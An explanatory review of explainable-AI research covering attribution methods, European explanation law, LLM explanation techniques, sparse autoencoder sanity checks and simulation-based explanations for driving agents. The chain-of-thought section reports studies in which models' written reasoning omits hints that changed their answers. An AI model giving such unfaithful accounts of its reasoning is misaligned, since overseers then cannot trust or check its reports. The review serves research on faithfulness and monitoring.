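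The comparison with human experts answers critics who would ban opaque systems because their explanations are imperfect. It is a weaker reply to Rudin, who compares an explained opaque model with an interpretable model of equal accuracy. If such an interpretable model exists, the doctor can get equally accurate predictions without the doubtful explanation. The defence by Hatherley and colleagues is much stronger when no such model exists, especially since they recommend explanations as only one safeguard, alongside training for doctors and monitoring once a system is in use.

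### Understanding a model by its components

Climate scientists have long worked with models that no single person fully understands. A climate model simulates the atmosphere and oceans with physical equations and has separate components for processes such as cloud formation. O’Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, propose learning from how researchers find faults in these models. They distinguish three kinds of understanding:

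- Instrumental understanding is knowing how well a model performs on a test.
- Statistical understanding is knowing how its outputs vary with its inputs, which is what SHAP and saliency maps offer.
- Component-level understanding is knowing which part of the model caused a success or a failure.

In 1995 Gleckler and others investigated climate models in which the Southern Hemisphere's oceans carried heat northward, away from the pole. They suspected the models' cloud components. When they replaced the simulated effect of clouds on radiation with observations, the heat flowed towards the pole, as it should.

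O'Loughlin and colleagues describe a similar repair to a neural network for weather forecasting. The network became unstable in forecasts of ten days or more. Its developers traced the problem to a Fourier transform that treated the Earth's surface as flat and handled the poles badly. They replaced it with a version designed for a sphere, and the network stayed stable in forecasts of up to a year. A heat map over the input would have been little help, because the fault was in how the network represented the Earth's shape, not in which data it relied on.

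Component-level understanding is easier if the developers plan for it. Beucler and others built a climate network with layers that enforce the conservation of energy and water. An unconstrained network predicted better under familiar conditions but broke the conservation laws badly, averaging 458 on the team's measure of violations, compared with 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the constrained network. In a climate 4 degrees warmer, the constrained network predicted better than the unconstrained one, as did a third network that was only penalized for breaking the laws during training. Good performance therefore did not require special layers, but the layers made it clear why the network obeyed the laws.

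These researchers knew from physics what a correct component should do. A parole model has no equivalent of the conservation of energy, so it would be much harder to tell whether one of its layers was at fault. Components also interact, and O’Loughlin and colleagues accept that some behaviour cannot be attributed to any one of them. Their approach is most useful to developers and inspectors, and would not explain to a patient or loan applicant why they received a particular result.

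### When the explainer has an interest in the answer

A developer looking for a bug wants a correct explanation, but a lender facing a complaint may prefer one that makes its refusal of a loan look reasonable. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this conflict of interest makes post-hoc methods unsuitable for settling disputes. Whoever provides the explanation can choose the method, its settings and the baseline. The person affected has little basis for challenging that choice because there is no agreed correct answer.

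The earlier example of a lender that requires income minus twice the debt to be at least £25,000 shows how much the baseline matters. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and a debt of £10,000 has a result of £10,000. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with one of three successful customers, each of whom has a result of £30,000:

| Customer used as baseline | Score for income | Score for debt |
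|---|---|---|
| Income £50,000, debt £10,000 | −£20,000 | £0 |
| Income £30,000, no debt | £0 | −£20,000 |
| Income £40,000, debt £5,000 | −£10,000 | −£10,000 |

SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT would all give these scores, because the rule is linear. Every row adds up to the correct difference of −£20,000. But the first row attributes it all to income and the second attributes it all to debt, and an applicant who sees only one row cannot know that the others exist. People who want to mislead can also manipulate explanations.

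An independent examiner with access to the model could avoid the problem by running test cases, such as pairs of applications that differ only in debt. Bordt and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms can often achieve the aims of transparency laws better than post-hoc explanations. Rudin adds that companies profit from selling opaque models but do not necessarily suffer the consequences of individual mistakes. For example, a typing error on a form may keep a prisoner in jail for extra years without any loss to the company that designed the form.

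### What European law requires

Rudin complained that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) left it unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The EU Court of Justice partly answered this question in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had found the customer not creditworthy enough. The customer wanted to know how the check had worked.

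The Court ruled that people in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. That wording suggests that a plausible explanation unconnected to the calculation would not satisfy the law. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula or a description of every step of the calculation is not enough. The Court did not prescribe a method, but it said that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be sufficient, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

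It also limited companies' ability to refuse by citing trade secrets. A company that claims trade secret protection must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. This gives the person affected some of the independent scrutiny needed for a choice between baselines.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies even when a person makes the decision on the basis of an AI system's output, whereas the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those made solely by automated means. Article 86 covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including many in hiring, credit and law enforcement, if the decision significantly affects someone who believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role and "the main elements of the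 decision taken". That wording does not clearly require the organisation to explain the model's internal calculation.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that amendments had postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It is less clear whether the right to an explanation was also postponed, because Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main duties.

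Neither law requires an interpretable model, but Rudin has proposed banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would let organisations use opaque models but require them to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. That would replace general claims about a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability with figures for each task. But a company that profits from an opaque model has little reason to build a strong interpretable alternative, so outsiders would need enough access to the data to try to build one themselves.

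## Do the methods carry over to large language models?

Explaining a refused loan means dividing one number, the model's output, among a few dozen features. A large language model reads its input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. The input may contain thousands of tokens and the answer hundreds, so whoever wants an explanation must first choose which number to explain and which parts of the input to score.

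A common choice of number is the log probability of the answer that the model gave:

log P(answer) = Σ log P(token | input and earlier tokens)

Suppose a model answers a question about a passage with "Arthur Woolf", and gives the first token a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.9, so the whole answer has a probability of 0.45. If deleting one sentence from the passage lowers the first probability to 0.1, the answer's probability falls to 0.09. Its log probability falls by about 1.6, and this drop is the sentence's score. The score depends on the exact wording of the answer. If the model would now write "the engineer Woolf" instead, the deleted sentence still gets a large score, although the answer means the same.

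Exact Shapley values for the words of a 200-word passage would require evaluating 2²⁰⁰ coalitions, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) uses a perturbation method called MExGen, which scores whole sentences first and then only the words in the highest-scoring sentence. For ten sentences of 20 words each, the two steps require about a million coalitions, and approximations reduce that further. The shortcut can miss an important word in a low-scoring sentence.

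### Attention weights

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use attention weights to mix information from different tokens. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so they look like importance scores, and the model computes them anyway.

Jain and Wallace disputed this interpretation in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They tested older recurrent networks on text classification and question answering, and found that attention weights were only weakly correlated with gradients and with the effect of removing words. For many inputs, they also found very different attention weights that produced nearly the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that swapping the weights while leaving the rest of the network unchanged produces a model that training would never reach. They trained whole alternative networks instead, and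 argued that whether attention is an explanation depends on what one means by the term.

Researchers still disagree about whether attention is faithful. Bastings and Filippova argued in *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) that anyone who wants to know which inputs mattered should use saliency methods, which were designed to answer that question. Hong and Roth left attention out of their 2026 comparison, partly because of this disagreement.

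A token with a large attention weight can still contribute little, because the weight is multiplied by the token's value. If one token has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5, the first contributes 0.09 to the mix and the second contributes 0.5. A model with 32 layers and 32 sets of weights in each also has 1,024 sets to choose from. As with image patches, a position in a later layer may also hold information from other positions, so a large weight does not necessarily mean that the word at that position was important.

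### Relevance propagation and interactions

*AttnLRP* (2024), by Achtibat and others, adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to attention by splitting relevance equally between the weights and the values. In the example above, the mix is 0.59. If its relevance is also 0.59, the second token's share is 0.5, with 0.25 going to its value and 0.25 to its weight. The method then traces the weight's 0.25 back to the tokens that determined the weight.

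Explaining one output token with the method takes about as much computation as one backward pass, far less than perturbation takes on a long input. Achtibat and others reported better results than earlier methods in perturbation tests on models such as Llama 2 and Mixtral. In *Revisiting LRP* (2025), Bakish and others found that existing versions lost some relevance because they ignored the part of a transformer that encodes word order. They reported further improvements after adding it, including on Llama 3. These results still depend on tests that alter the input, which have the same weaknesses here as they do on images.

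Both versions give each token a single score, which can hide the effect of a phrase. Suppose a sentiment model outputs 0 for an empty review, −1 for "not", −2 for "bad" and 1 for "not bad". The Shapley values are

"not": (−1 + 3)/2 = 1 and "bad": (−2 + 2)/2 = 0

The score of zero for "bad" is misleading, because removing the word changes the output from 1 to −1. Writing the model as a sum makes the interaction visible:

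output = −1 × not − 2 × bad + 4 × (not and bad)

An input of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs of tokens and more than 166 million groups of three, too many to test them all. *SPEX* (2025), by Kang and others, assumes that only a few interactions matter. It hides tokens in patterns borrowed from error-correcting codes, then works out the large interactions from the combined results. This extends the search to about a thousand features but requires running the model tens of thousands of times.

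*ProxySPEX* (2025), by Butler and others, needs about a tenth as many runs. It relies on the fact that, in language models, when a large group of words interacts strongly, smaller groups within it usually do too. The method fits decision trees to the model's outputs on partly hidden inputs and extracts the interactions from the trees. Its explanations reconstructed the model's outputs about 20% more faithfully than single-feature scores did. Thousands of runs is still a lot of computation for explaining one answer, and a list of interactions is harder to read than highlighted text.

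### Explanations that the model writes

A language model can also generate a written explanation of its answer. This may be a rationale, written after the answer to justify it, or a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning written before the answer. Both are easy to produce and read.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, measured whether people could use such explanations to predict a model's answers to related questions. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco rarely eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly was not hard to find.

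Chen and colleagues define an explanation's precision as the share of such expectations that turn out to be right. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, precision was about 80% on tasks with two possible answers, where guessing would give 50%. Chain of thought was not substantially more precise than rationales. Precision did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations, so training a model to write explanations that people like may not improve precision. To check the measure, the researchers made a model justify answers it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

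Longer answers are harder to predict because the same content can take many forms. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore split each explanation into small pieces of information and measured precision, the share of those pieces that appeared in the model's output for a new input. GPT-4 Turbo's precision was 0.81 to 0.89 on news summaries but only 0.51 to 0.59 on medical suggestions.

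The summary result is less impressive than it looks because many of the explanations were general, such as that a summary should include the key event, and a competent summary would usually do that anyway. The study also did not compare these predictions with ones made without the explanation. The medical result is uncertain because GPT-4 Turbo also did the splitting, and human annotators judged its splits accurate for only 57% of the medical explanations, against 96% for the summaries.

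### Attributions and rationales compared

Hong and Roth tested both kinds of explanation in the same way. They used 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. The two questions in each pair were about the same passage. Some questions have no answer in the passage, and the model should decline to answer those. Three models with 7 to 8 billion weights answered both questions in each pair. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, predicted each model's second answer, with and without an explanation of the first.

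MExGen supplied the attributions, which fixed templates turned into sentences such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of predictions that matched the model's answer exactly:

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
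| Top sentence and top token | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Rationale written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Top sentence and token, reworded by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Top token | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Highlighting a single word did not help, and neither did more fluent wording. Sentences chosen at random added only 4.5 points for Llama, so MExGen's choice of sentence mattered. Quoting the top three sentences instead of one raised the average gain across the models from 13.8 to 16.9 points.

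But an explanation may help the judge by giving it information about the passage rather than about the model. The judge prompts in the paper's appendix don't include the passage. In one case, without an explanation, the judge predicted that the model would date the Office of Eastern Medicine to 1890. The model's chain of thought mentioned that the passage covered only the Office of Western Medicine, and after seeing this, the judge correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. Anyone who had read the passage could have given the judge that information.

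Another of Hong and Roth's experiments supports this interpretation. Llama's chain of thought added 24.0 points when the judge predicted Llama's answers and an average of 18.2 points when the judge predicted the other two models' answers. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore did not depend on the reasoning coming from the model being predicted.

The results also depend on the judge. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge instead of GPT-5-mini, chain of thought still added 17.9 points for Llama, but the gain from the top sentence shrank from 16.9 points to 3.9. In a separate test, Hong and Roth trained small student models to imitate the three models' answers, and only chain of thought consistently improved the imitation. In this setting, chain of thought's advantage over the other explanations is fairly robust, but the value of sentence attributions is much less certain.

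### Judges that do not need the explanation

Using a language model as judge is much cheaper than recruiting people, but the model's existing knowledge may make the explanation unnecessary. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested four judges on classifiers that sort biographies by occupation, film reviews by sentiment, and other texts by topic or emotion. The explanations were LIME scores, written rationales or concepts found inside the classifier.

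The researchers chose texts so that the classifier was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. A judge that always gave the true label would therefore agree with the classifier 50% of the time. Yet judges that saw only the task description and the names of the classes scored above 70% on several datasets. To reach 70%, a judge has to match at least 40% of the classifier's errors as well:

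0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

Many of the texts that were hard for the classifiers were evidently hard for the judges too. Explanations helped three of the judges slightly and did not help the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B. The content of the explanation often made little difference. In the task of classifying dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the "dentist" class with terms such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against that class, but both methods scored 0.712.

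Earlier work replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1" so that the judge could not simply classify the text itself. Poché and colleagues show that this creates a different shortcut. They added a dummy explanation that only reveals the hidden name, for instance by linking "Class_0" with "surgeon". It contains nothing about how the classifier works, but it beat every real concept method.

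The judges may still have used the explanations. The gains were clearest on a hard dataset of similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where a judge's own knowledge helps less. The judges were fairly small, with at most 15 billion weights, and did not reason step by step, so stronger ones might behave differently. Poché and colleagues recommend testing on more of the classifier's errors and always including the dummy explanation, so that a method gets credit only for what it adds.

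### Is the written reasoning faithful?

A chain of thought can help someone predict a model's behaviour but leave out what caused an answer, even though the model reads its reasoning before answering. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and others, 2023) showed that when the correct answer in every worked example was "(A)", models became more likely to choose "(A)" on new questions and gave other reasons for it. Newer models trained to reason at length have the same problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of them and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *A positive case for faithfulness* (Mayne and others, 2026) nevertheless found that models' explanations of themselves do help to predict their behaviour.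 Both findings can hold because an explanation can be informative about most inputs and still omit an influence that the user would most want to know about. As with heat maps, a chain of thought that looks harmless is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders look for concepts in a model's activations without anyone naming the concepts in advance. The idea behind them is that a layer represents more concepts than it has units, by giving each concept a direction and using only a few at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations x from such directions:

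x ≈ Σ zⱼ dⱼ

Each d is a direction and each z is its strength, which is zero for most directions on any given token. The standard version is trained to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

where x̂ is the rebuilt list and λ sets the penalty for using many directions. Suppose x is (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Three units of the first and four of the second rebuild x exactly, with a penalty of 7λ. Five units of the third do the same for 5λ, so training favours the single direction.

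A real autoencoder has far more directions than a person could label, so researchers automate the labelling. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 directions for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. To label a direction, one language model reads the passages that activate it most strongly and writes a description, such as "terms related to measurements". Another model then uses the description to predict which of 100 passages activate the direction. A high score on this test means the description fits, and researchers have often taken it as a sign that the autoencoder found a real concept.

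Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea behind the original weight test for saliency maps to language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, the descriptions of the autoencoders' features scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models, especially with the larger models. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control where the same word produced different random numbers each time it appeared.

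That control suggests that even a random network usually treats a word in a similar way each time, so an autoencoder can find a direction that responds to "Monday" and a language model can easily describe it. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each direction's activity was spread across tokens. A direction that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to four has about 1.4. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. The trained models' directions were more abstract, but the usual scores did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score is not evidence that autoencoders learn anything from training. They do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from it.

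Korznikov and colleagues left the language model alone and randomized the autoencoder. In one version, the directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, which they call soft-frozen, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. They compared these with fully trained autoencoders on several standard tests:

- Interpretability, the score for automatic descriptions, was 0.87 for the random baseline and 0.90 for the trained autoencoder.
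- Probing, which tests whether a single direction can identify a concept such as sentiment, gave 0.69 and 0.72.
- Causal editing, which tests whether changing a few strengths can move Paris to Japan without also changing the language people speak there, gave 0.73 and 0.72.

The directions in the soft-frozen version are only partly random. Its cosine similarity limit of 0.8 lets training turn a direction by up to 37 degrees, which is enough to give it a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any other direction in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions. The versions with fully fixed directions did worse on some tests, scoring 0.57 to 0.62 on causal editing and 0.58 on reconstructing the activations, where a trained autoencoder reached 0.85. But on probing, fixed random directions matched the trained ones in at least one setting, at 0.70 each. With tens of thousands of directions, some will match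 a given concept by chance.

A test on artificial data avoids this ambiguity because the right answer is known. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time and some active much more often than others. Four types of autoencoder rebuilt the data fairly well, each accounting for about 71% of its variation. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all among the most frequent, and the best recovered 43%. An autoencoder can evidently rebuild activations fairly well without finding most of the directions that produced them.

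Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general. A new design that clearly beat the random baselines would be better evidence that autoencoders can find real concepts. The features are also unstable, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out, because autoencoders trained with different random seeds learn different sets of them. A developer who finds a direction labelled "deception" therefore has a hypothesis, which they can test by changing the direction's strength and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the label predicts.

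## Why do agents that act over time need a different kind of explanation, and does simulation supply it?

A passenger in a self-driving car asks why it has moved into the left lane. In an example from *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023), another vehicle has just cut in front and begun to slow down, so staying behind it would make the journey longer. A heat map over the car's camera image might highlight the other vehicle. But it could look the same whether the car changed lanes to save time or to avoid a crash, and it would not show what would have happened if the car had stayed in its lane.

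The car is an agent, a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts it to maximize the total reward, such as points in a game, that the agent collects over time. A good action may therefore bring no immediate reward and make sense only because of what it leads to.

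Feature attributions can show which parts of an observation raised a driving agent's score for "change lanes", but not that changing lanes eventually saved six seconds. Counterfactuals for single predictions are also harder to use for agents. Changing one entry on a loan application leaves the other entries as they were, but if the car stays in its lane, other drivers may respond differently and everything the car observes afterwards may change.

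### Saliency maps of game-playing agents

Researchers have often used saliency maps to explain agents anyway. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them together made 46 claims about agents' behaviour that relied on saliency maps. All 46 claims treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also included an explanation of its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence, which in one case was more saliency maps.

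Some of the claims were untestable. One said that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is hard to think of a result that would disprove this. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which objects are bright on the map, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour results. A researcher can then change the objects and check whether the agent behaves as predicted.

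Atrey and colleagues did this for two Atari games, using versions that let them set the position of every object. They changed the state of the game and let the game draw the new screen. Ordinary saliency methods for agents instead blur or mask pixels, which can produce screens the game would never show. Atrey and colleagues used three kinds of saliency map, based on gradients, on blurring small regions and on masking whole objects.

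In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A well-known claim is that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall, which lets the ball reach the top layers. The map was bright around the tunnel. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general, the bright area should have followed the tunnel when the researchers slid the wall sideways. But the brightness depended heavily on where the tunnel was, fading when the wall moved left and increasing when it moved right. Mirroring the bricks, alone or with the ball and paddle, also changed the pattern.

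The second game, Amidar, resembles Pac-Man. The on-screen score was often as bright on the map as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used the score to track its place on a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues tried resetting the score, replacing it with random numbers, fixing it, and making it count down from 3,000. Each change affected the agent's reward, usually because the agent died early, but the brightness of the score hardly changed. The correlation between changes in reward and brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The map correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, but it looked much the same whether the agent was playing well or badly.

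The third claim was that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies, because enemies seemed brighter when they were close. Over 1,000 frames, distance and brightness were at most weakly related. Two of the five correlations were statistically significant, but they had opposite signs. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, all five correlations were between −0.07 and 0.04.

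These experiments covered one type of agent and only two games, and they do not show that the maps were wrong about the network. The Breakout agent may have responded to tunnels only in familiar places, in which case a faithful map should change when the tunnel moves. The mistake was to infer a general purpose from a bright area on the map. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses about an agent but need other evidence to support an explanation.

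### Sampling alternative futures

Atrey and colleagues altered a game to test explanations that people had already proposed. A simulation-based explanation starts from the reruns instead: software reruns the environment with an action, event or agent changed, and builds the explanation from what happens. (This is different from simulatability, despite the similar name.)

Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues developed CEMA (Causal Explanations in Multi-Agent systems) to answer the lane-change question. It relies on a psychological model by Quillien and Lucas, in which people imagine alternatives close to what happened and pick the cause that most consistently accompanies the outcome. If a drunk driver hits a tree, people tend to blame the drinking rather than the tree, because in similar situations a drunk driver might crash into something else, while a sober one would usually not crash.

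CEMA has three steps:

1. Rewind the recorded scene to a moment before the action.
2. Simulate many possible futures from that moment, recording in each one whether the car takes the action, what the other vehicles do, and what rewards the car receives.
3. Compare the futures that contain the action with those that do not.

The comparison gives two kinds of answer. A teleological explanation states the purpose of the action, which CEMA finds by comparing each component of the reward, such as travel time or collisions:

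effect = average reward with the action − average reward without it

A mechanistic explanation describes what the other vehicles did that caused the car's action. To find this, CEMA looks for events that are more common in the futures where the car takes that action.

Suppose the car changes lanes in 55 of 100 simulated futures. It reaches its destination in 20 seconds on average in those futures and 26 seconds in the other 45, and it never crashes. The purpose of the lane change is then to save time. The vehicle ahead slows down in 50 futures, and the car changes lanes in 45 of those but in only 10 of the rest, so the slowing vehicle is a likely cause of the lane change. A third vehicle moves off from a junction in 40 futures, and the car changes lanes in 22 of them. This is 55%, the same as the overall rate, so the third vehicle probably had no influence.

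CEMA fits a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, rather than comparing percentages one at a time. The regression predicts whether the car takes the action from yes-or-no features such as "vehicle 1 decelerates", and CEMA ranks the features by their weights. This is close to what LIME does, except that CEMA varies the course of events instead of greying out parts of an input. The weights are therefore a feature attribution and have some of the usual problems. If a vehicle always slows down when it is about to turn, the regression has no clear basis for dividing the credit between slowing and turning. And in a simulation where drivers react to one another, a vehicle may brake because the car cut in front of it. That braking will also be correlated with the lane change, even though it is an effect of the lane change.

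The simulated futures also have to differ enough to compare. The driving software that Gyevnar and colleagues used predicts where each other vehicle is heading, and may give one route almost all the probability. CEMA therefore adds 0.1 to the probability of every option and rescales the results to sum to 1. Probabilities of 1, 0 and 0 become about 0.85, 0.08 and 0.08, so the simulation sometimes includes the unlikely routes.

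In the lane-change example, CEMA answered that changing lanes would "decrease the time to reach the goal". When asked why that was faster, it answered that the other vehicle was slower and decelerating. It also identified the earlier cutting-in as a cause, because it analyses events before and after the start of the action separately.

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on four driving scenarios, simulating 100 futures for each question. The causes it found agreed with explanations published by the developers of the driving software, two of whom also worked on CEMA. It found the same main causes in an extended version of the lane-change scenario with 20 vehicles and 180 features, most of them irrelevant. It also found them with only a few simulated futures, and when the predictions of other vehicles' behaviour were much less certain. This last test supports using CEMA with imprecise predictions,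 but did not cover mistakes in the simulated physics or in the car's own policy.

In one survey, 54 participants watched animations of the scenarios and explained the car's behaviour in their own words. In another, 200 participants rated a mixture of CEMA's explanations and the best human ones on a five-point scale. On average, CEMA's explanations were rated at least as highly as the human ones. When the survey did not highlight which explanations were CEMA's, the human ones scored 0.22 points lower, a significant difference.

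Participants who answered questions about trust after reading the explanations reported slightly more trust in self-driving cars (0.11 points) than those who answered beforehand, and trust was low in both groups. This is weak evidence for CEMA in particular, because only five of the 30 explanations for each scenario came from CEMA. The study also did not test whether the explanations helped anyone predict what the car would do. Hase and Bansal found that people's ratings of an explanation are a poor guide to whether it helps them make such predictions.

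### Letting a language model ask the questions

CEMA needs a model that can generate futures with suitable probabilities, and its developers had to translate each passenger's question into code by hand. AXIS, short for Agentic eXplanations via Interrogative Simulation, avoids both by having a language model decide what to simulate. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*. The language model can send four queries to the simulator:

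- "add" puts a new vehicle into the scene, with a given starting point and destination.
- "remove" reruns the scene without a particular vehicle.
- "whatif" makes a vehicle take certain actions from a given time onwards.
- "what" looks up what a vehicle was doing at a given time and changes nothing.

When a user asks a question, software converts the record of the scene into text, including the vehicles' positions and speeds and the names of their manoeuvres, such as "give way". It has to name the manoeuvres because language models have trouble with long lists of steering and acceleration values. The language model reads this text and chooses a query. The simulator then rewinds to the right moment, makes the change specified in the query and runs the scene to its end, with the other vehicles free to respond. The software converts the result into text, along with the car's rewards, and the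 language model writes a provisional explanation. This repeats for up to ten rounds, or until the language model stops it, and the model then writes a final answer based on all the information it has received.

In the conference version of the paper, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) show the queries behind one answer. The user wants to know why the self-driving car, Vehicle 0, moved to the left lane. Times are in simulation steps, with 20 steps per second.

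| Query | Result | What the language model concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Remove vehicle 1 | Vehicle 0 stays in its lane | The lane change was a response to vehicle 1 |
| What if vehicle 0 had stayed in its lane from step 40? | Both vehicles continue in the same lane | Staying would have been less safe and less efficient |
| What was vehicle 1 doing at step 40? | Moving to the right lane | Vehicle 1 was merging into vehicle 0's lane |
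| What was vehicle 2 doing at step 60? | Giving way | Vehicle 2 had no influence |

The final explanation was that vehicle 1's earlier lane change had blocked vehicle 0's path and slowed it down. The first two rows support this well, because the simulator tested what happened without vehicle 1 and if vehicle 0 stayed where it was. The last row is weaker evidence, because vehicle 2 could have had an influence even though it was giving way. Removing vehicle 2 would have been a better test.

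The language model can also add reasons that no simulation has tested. In the 2025 version, five language models explained a lane change of this kind with AXIS, and all five explanations gave vehicle 1 as the cause. But in Llama 3.3's explanation the car was probably avoiding a conflict or making space, while in o4-mini's it was avoiding braking. The reference explanation was that vehicle 1 would have slowed the car down. Reruns can show that the car responded to vehicle 1, but finding the purpose of the lane change requires comparing the rewards, which CEMA does by calculation and AXIS leaves to the language model.

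### How well AXIS did

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten simulated driving scenarios with up to five vehicles each. Five scenarios had normal driving, two had a driver who behaved irrationally, and three had a vehicle hidden from view. Five language models each answered 22 questions, such as "Why did vehicle 0 not stop?", both with AXIS and with only the text record of the scene. All five models are now old, and smaller models that the team tried could not use the queries properly.

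Another language model, Claude 3.5, judged the answers. It scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for correctness, by comparing it with a description of the scenario that the team had written, and for preference, which combined ratings of detail, satisfaction, completeness and trust. It also tried to predict the car's destination and next manoeuvre from the explanation, with four options for each. The table shows the results without AXIS and then with it:

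| Language model | Correctness | Preference | Destination predicted | Next manoeuvre predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00, 3.23 | 2.86, 2.50 | 59%, 73% | 59%, 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64, 3.18 | 2.69, 3.49 | 50%, 73% | 59%, 45% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 3.14, 3.59 | 2.81, 2.36 | 45%, 64% | 27%, 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59, 4.23 | 3.19, 3.15 | 55%, 68% | 59%, 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73, 4.00 | 3.33, 3.37 | 50%, 50% | 59%, 50% |

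(The paper's text lists o1 where its table of results has o4-mini.)

Correctness rose for all five language models, and prediction of the destination rose for four. Prediction of the next manoeuvre and preference each rose for two models and fell for three, though some of the changes were tiny.

The differences are small compared with the uncertainty. GPT-4.1's correctness rose by 0.23, but the standard errors of its two scores were 0.27 and 0.34. The largest gain, o4-mini's 0.64, is only about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference if the two scores are independent. GPT-4.1's improvement in predicting the destination amounts to three more right answers out of 22. Comparing the scores question by question might give a clearer result, because each language model answered the same questions both times. Correctness rose for all five models, which is somewhat more convincing, although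 they shared the same questions and judge.

The reported scores also favour AXIS because they come from its "best round". AXIS produces an explanation after every round, and the team selected the one with the best combination of preference and correctness scores, two of the measures in the table. A language model without AXIS had only one attempt. If a judge gave every explanation a 2, 3 or 4 at random, a single explanation would average 3, but the best of five would average about 3.9.

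The paper's appendix gives scores for each scenario averaged over all rounds, which show how much selecting the best round mattered. Weighted by the number of questions, average correctness with AXIS was about 3.2 for GPT-4.1 and 3.3 for DeepSeek-V3, so their gains do not depend on that selection. o4-mini averaged about 3.85, so less than half of its gain remains. Llama averaged about 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 about 3.7, practically the same as without AXIS. These averages include early drafts based on a single query, so they may understate the quality of the finished explanations.

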